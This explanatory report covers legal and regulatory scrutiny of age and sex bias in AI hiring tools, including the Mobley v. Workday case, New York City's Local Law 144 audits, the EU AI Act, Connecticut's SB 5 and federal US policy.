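Nearly four years after Mobley sued Workday, the plaintiffs' expert had not compared the results of older and younger applicants. Workday told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify age. But the audits that changed only a graduation date show that software can produce unequal results by age without age as an input. Those results are also harder to find if nobody records age.

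Workday also argues that applicants describe the same rejections and silence at 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail everywhere, so similar accounts do not establish that the gap in rejection rates between older and younger applicants was the same at both groups of employers. An equal gap would count against the plaintiffs. A better test would compare this gap at the same employers before and after they switched a feature on, using graduation years to estimate age.

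The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The hearing is about whether the applicants can sue together, so even a decision in their favour would not be a finding of bias.

### New York City's audits leave out age

New York City was the first place to make employers publish bias audits of hiring software. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

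The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, including combinations of the two, but it does not have to include age. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls it a study of disparate impact on a narrow set of groups rather than a "bias audit". A company could pass every year while its chatbot rejected most applicants over 50, and the audit would not reveal a disadvantage specific to older women.

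Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only about 20 (5%). Of the published audits, 96% had ratios above 0.80, but this is weak evidence that hiring software in the city is fair, because employers with poor results have the most reason not to publish. The missing reports are also weak evidence of lawbreaking, because an employer without one may not use a tool that the law covers.

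The city has done little to find out which explanation is right. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to a summary of the audit reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants who don't know that software screened them are unlikely to complain about it. The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. A separate city law, *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

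### Other laws

The EU's AI Act is broader. It classes AI systems used in employment as high-risk and requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring after a system goes on the market. Article 72 makes the provider, usually the vendor, collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Galdón-Clavell reports that a package agreed in May 2026 postponed the deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

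Continuous monitoring could catch changes that a yearly audit misses. But the vendor has the duty to monitor, while the deploying company holds much of the evidence, such as who applied and who reached the shortlist. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies demand access to a vendor's documentation and test results before they buy. She also wants deployers to monitor outcomes continuously with support from independent evaluators. Her employer, Eticas, carries out such audits and so has an interest in this advice, but the gaps in Barcelona Activa's records support it.

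*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since 1 October 2026 employers in Connecticut cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing out that they used an automated tool. The law, SB 5, does not require them to test the tool, but the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of testing. From 1 October 2027, employers must also give fuller notice of a tool's purpose and the kinds of data it uses. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Illinois has required notice and banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026.

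In April 2025, by contrast, Executive Order 14281 told US federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal results. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law at work, also deleted its guidance on measuring such results from AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The practical effect may be limited, because even before the order the EEOC had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), although it had filed a brief in support of Mobley.

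The order does not repeal the discrimination laws, so applicants can still sue, as the March 2026 ruling in Mobley's case confirmed, but they must find the evidence themselves. Federal guidelines offer limited help with age, because the 1978 document that is the source of the 0.80 warning level does not apply to age discrimination.

| Rule | What someone must measure | Age | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
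| New York City, Local Law 144 | Selection rates, in a yearly independent audit | Not required | Enforcement began in July 2023 |
| EU AI Act | Performance throughout the system's life | No set ratio for any group | From 2 December 2027 for hiring systems |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Nothing, but evidence of testing may count | Testing is optional | Since 1 October 2026, with fuller notices a year later |
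| US federal age discrimination law | Nothing in advance, but people who sue must show the unequal result | Applies from age 40 | In force |

All four rules concern work, so the hotel chain's booking chatbot falls outside them, even if it gives older guests vaguer answers. A career chatbot that advises women to ask for less pay may not need the New York audit either, because it isn't used to hire or promote anyone. For chatbots like these, the company has to decide whether to check for bias.
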